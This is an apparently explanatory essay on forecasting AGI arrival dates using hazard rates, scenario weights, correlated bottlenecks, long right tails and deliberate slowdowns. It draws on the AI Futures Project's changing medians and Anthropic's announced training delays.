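The median can also move when nothing surprising happens. If 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster keeps all the later rates the same, the median jumps from mid-2030 to October 2034, while the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 falls only from 62 to 53 percent. So the probability by a fixed date is often more informative than the median, especially for people who expect either early AGI or a long wait, because their cumulative probability tends to be near 50 percent around the time they expect progress to slow.

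The same evidence can affect the probabilities for near and distant dates differently, so a forecast for one fixed date may not be enough. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. He saw a reasonable case for raising his estimate of the chance that this would happen by 2033, since steady growth in time horizons made that trend more trustworthy, but he thought the reasons for lowering it were stronger.

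### Combining scenarios

A forecaster who isn't sure whether inputs will slow can give each possibility a weight and average the probabilities. The weights and rates below are also invented.

| Scenario | Weight | Hazard rate | AGI by end of 2029 | AGI by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing fast | 20% | 20% throughout | 49% | 87% |
| Inputs slow | 50% | 20% to 2029, then 5% | 49% | 62% |
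| AI research replaces input growth | 30% | 20% in 2027, then 40% | 71% | 99% |
| Combined | | | 56% | 78% |

The scenario weights should change as time passes without AGI. If 2029 ends without AGI, the chance that AI research is replacing input growth falls from 30 to 19 percent, because AGI would probably have arrived by then in that scenario. The combined hazard rate peaks at 26 percent in 2028, falls to 15 percent in 2030 and is below 8 percent by 2036. Most of the decline after 2030 happens because a longer wait makes the slow scenarios more likely, not because the rates within the scenarios change.

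METR's report on Anthropic affects both the rates and the weights, but not equally. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. He now thinks that improvements in AI add much more research labour than he previously believed, but he is less sure how much progress that labour can produce without extra compute. A doubling of the pace of progress is evidence against the view that a lack of compute would already have prevented such gains, but compute could still become the limit later.

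Someone who agrees with Davidson should raise the early hazard rates a lot and make a smaller increase in the weight on the scenario where AI replaces input growth. In the example, moving 10 points of weight to that scenario from the one where inputs slow raises the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 only from 56 to 58 percent, and by the end of 2035 from 78 to 82 percent.

### Limits that tend to arrive together

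The weights are easy to get wrong because the things that could slow progress are related. Suppose shortages of money, chips, electricity and training data each have a 20 percent chance of seriously holding back AI companies before 2030. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one such shortage would be 59 percent, but the chance of three or more would be less than 3 percent.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a financial crash, and that each limit has an 80 percent chance of causing trouble if the crash happens and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Each limit still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of hitting at least one falls to 35 percent, and the chance of hitting three or more rises to 16 percent. Companies can often work around one shortage, for example by paying more for electricity, but three at once would be much harder to overcome. Treating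 the limits as independent therefore overestimates the chance of a mild slowdown and underestimates the chance of a severe one.

Whitfill and colleagues also think it plausible that growth in compute and research staff will slow together. Hiring would then no longer soften the effect of a compute slowdown.

AI's contribution is also correlated with the other inputs. AI that can take over research is probably good enough to earn the revenue to buy more chips. If spending falls because customers are disappointed, AI is probably not good enough to run a laboratory. Suppose inputs have a 60 percent chance of slowing and AI has a 40 percent chance of taking over research. In the last column, the chance of AI taking over research is 70 percent if inputs keep growing and 20 percent if they slow.

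| Outcome | If unrelated | If related |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing and AI takes over research | 16% | 28% |
| Inputs keep growing but AI does not take over | 24% | 12% |
| Inputs slow but AI takes over research | 24% | 12% |
| Inputs slow and AI does not take over | 36% | 48% |

The relationship makes both the fastest and the slowest outcomes more likely, and halves the chance that AI makes up for a slowdown in inputs. The strength of the relationship is a guess, and it would be weaker if inputs slowed for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities, such as a war over Taiwan.

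### Long tails and the most likely year

AGI can't arrive before today, but it could arrive decades later than expected. The same imbalance applies to many steps in AI development. A step that usually takes six months can't finish much more than six months early, but it might take years. Suppose a milestone requires three steps in a row, and each has a 50 percent chance of taking six months, a 30 percent chance of taking a year and a 20 percent chance of taking three years. If every step takes its most likely time, the milestone arrives after 18 months, but the chance of that is only 12.5 percent, and the median is three years.

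Published forecasts have the same long right tail. The table shows the dates by which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the Automated Coder a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and the average hazard rates those dates imply.

| Author | 10% | 50% | 90% | Yearly rate before the median | Yearly rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 51% | 49% |
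| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 20% | 4% |

Lifland's rates are close to those in the first example. Kokotajlo's hardly fall after the median, so he gives little probability to a slowdown that postpones the Automated Coder into the 2030s. The three authors' 10 percent dates differed by only five months, but their 90 percent dates differed by 40 years.

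A forecaster's doubts about the model can account for much of the probability of a late arrival. Halstead's version of the model gave a nearly 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. Halstead lowered this to 80 percent, partly to allow for unknown problems. That roughly doubled the chance of a later arrival, from about 10 to 20 percent.

When a forecast has a long right tail, the most likely single year (the mode) usually comes before the median. In the first example, AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 16 percent in 2028 and 13 percent in 2029. The mode is therefore 2027, while the median is in 2030.

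Many readers of *AI 2027* missed this distinction. When the story came out, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode and 2028 his median, according to Astral Codex Ten's announcement post, *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the story explaining that 2027 had been the mode.

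The confusion continued when the AI Futures Project released its new model. The group complained that The Washington Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. That made his change of mind look about a year larger than it was. The Guardian and other newspapers compared the old mode with the model's result when every input was set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median of many simulations. They also presented this result as Kokotajlo's view, although the default inputs on the group's website were Lifland's.

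### How the AI Futures medians have moved

The table gives the authors' medians for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI, and shows how often a careful forecaster can change direction. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* says only that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
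| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date later in July 2025 after correcting errors in the model and seeing evidence that AI could slow programmers down. He moved it later again because of the new model's early results. His forecasts also depend heavily on his own judgement. In January 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out ways in which AI would speed up chip design and the wider economy.

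In April 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. By November, they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. An author who gave 65 percent has a median no later than 2027, but one who gave 35 percent could still have a median several years later, depending on how likely they think TED-AI is to arrive in each later year if it hasn't already.

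Forecasts from before August 2026 are not quite comparable with later ones. The group's documents implied that the authors had allowed for a possible government slowdown, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none.

Tadepalli finds people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that people shift their forecasts to earlier dates more readily than to later ones. Hazard rates may offer a way to test this. Each year without AGI should make a forecaster slightly less confident in early dates, so someone who makes large shifts to earlier dates after dramatic news should also make many small shifts to later dates in quiet periods. A forecaster who makes only the large shifts will end up with dates that are too early.

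Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI Futures both moved their medians later during 2025, Kokotajlo by about two and a half years and Lifland by three and a half. Before that, Lifland had moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Five revisions in the same direction suggest he had been reacting too little to evidence for early dates. At first he had deliberately discounted such dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were more likely to believe in them.

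Tadepalli's complaint fits the reaction in November 2026 better, because the group published its new forecasts only five days after METR's heavily redacted report. Two forecasters' histories can't show whether people in general are biased. A better test would be whether those who moved their dates after the report move them back if Anthropic's pace falls, or if its staff turn out to value AI no more than OpenAI's do.

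### Deliberate slowdowns

The group's forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns, so a reader who wants the probability of what will actually happen has to account for them separately. For example, if TED-AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028 without one, and there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would cut this to 15 percent, the overall probability is (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × 15) = 39.5 percent.

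Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

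The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the postponed run with better methods. The estimate covers only the delay to pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could matter more. Another wondered whether the company had just reached a natural break between training runs.

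Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay a SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The 14-day wait has more effect than the six-week delay because it interrupts the feedback loop with every new model. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, Lifland would expect it to delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

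To turn these delays into probabilities, suppose again that TED-AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028, with a constant hazard rate throughout 2027. A three-day delay lowers that chance to about 49.7 percent, a four-week delay to 47 percent, and a four-month delay to 37 percent. The reductions would be larger if most of the probability fell late in the year.

The forecasting company FutureSearch thinks a scenario like *AI 2027* is much less likely if Anthropic is in the lead, because its safety policy makes it likely to intervene or slow down at certain levels of risk. On Lifland's estimates, nothing Anthropic has done so far would delay AGI by more than a few weeks, so FutureSearch's argument depends on the company taking much stronger action. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he says Anthropic would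 stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A slowdown is also more likely if AI is advancing quickly, since rapid progress alarms governments and companies. In the example with a 30 percent chance of a slowdown, suppose the chance is 50 percent in cases where TED-AI would otherwise arrive before 2028 and 10 percent in the rest. If a slowdown still prevents 70 percent of the arrivals it affects, the overall probability of TED-AI before 2028 falls from 39.5 to 32.5 percent.
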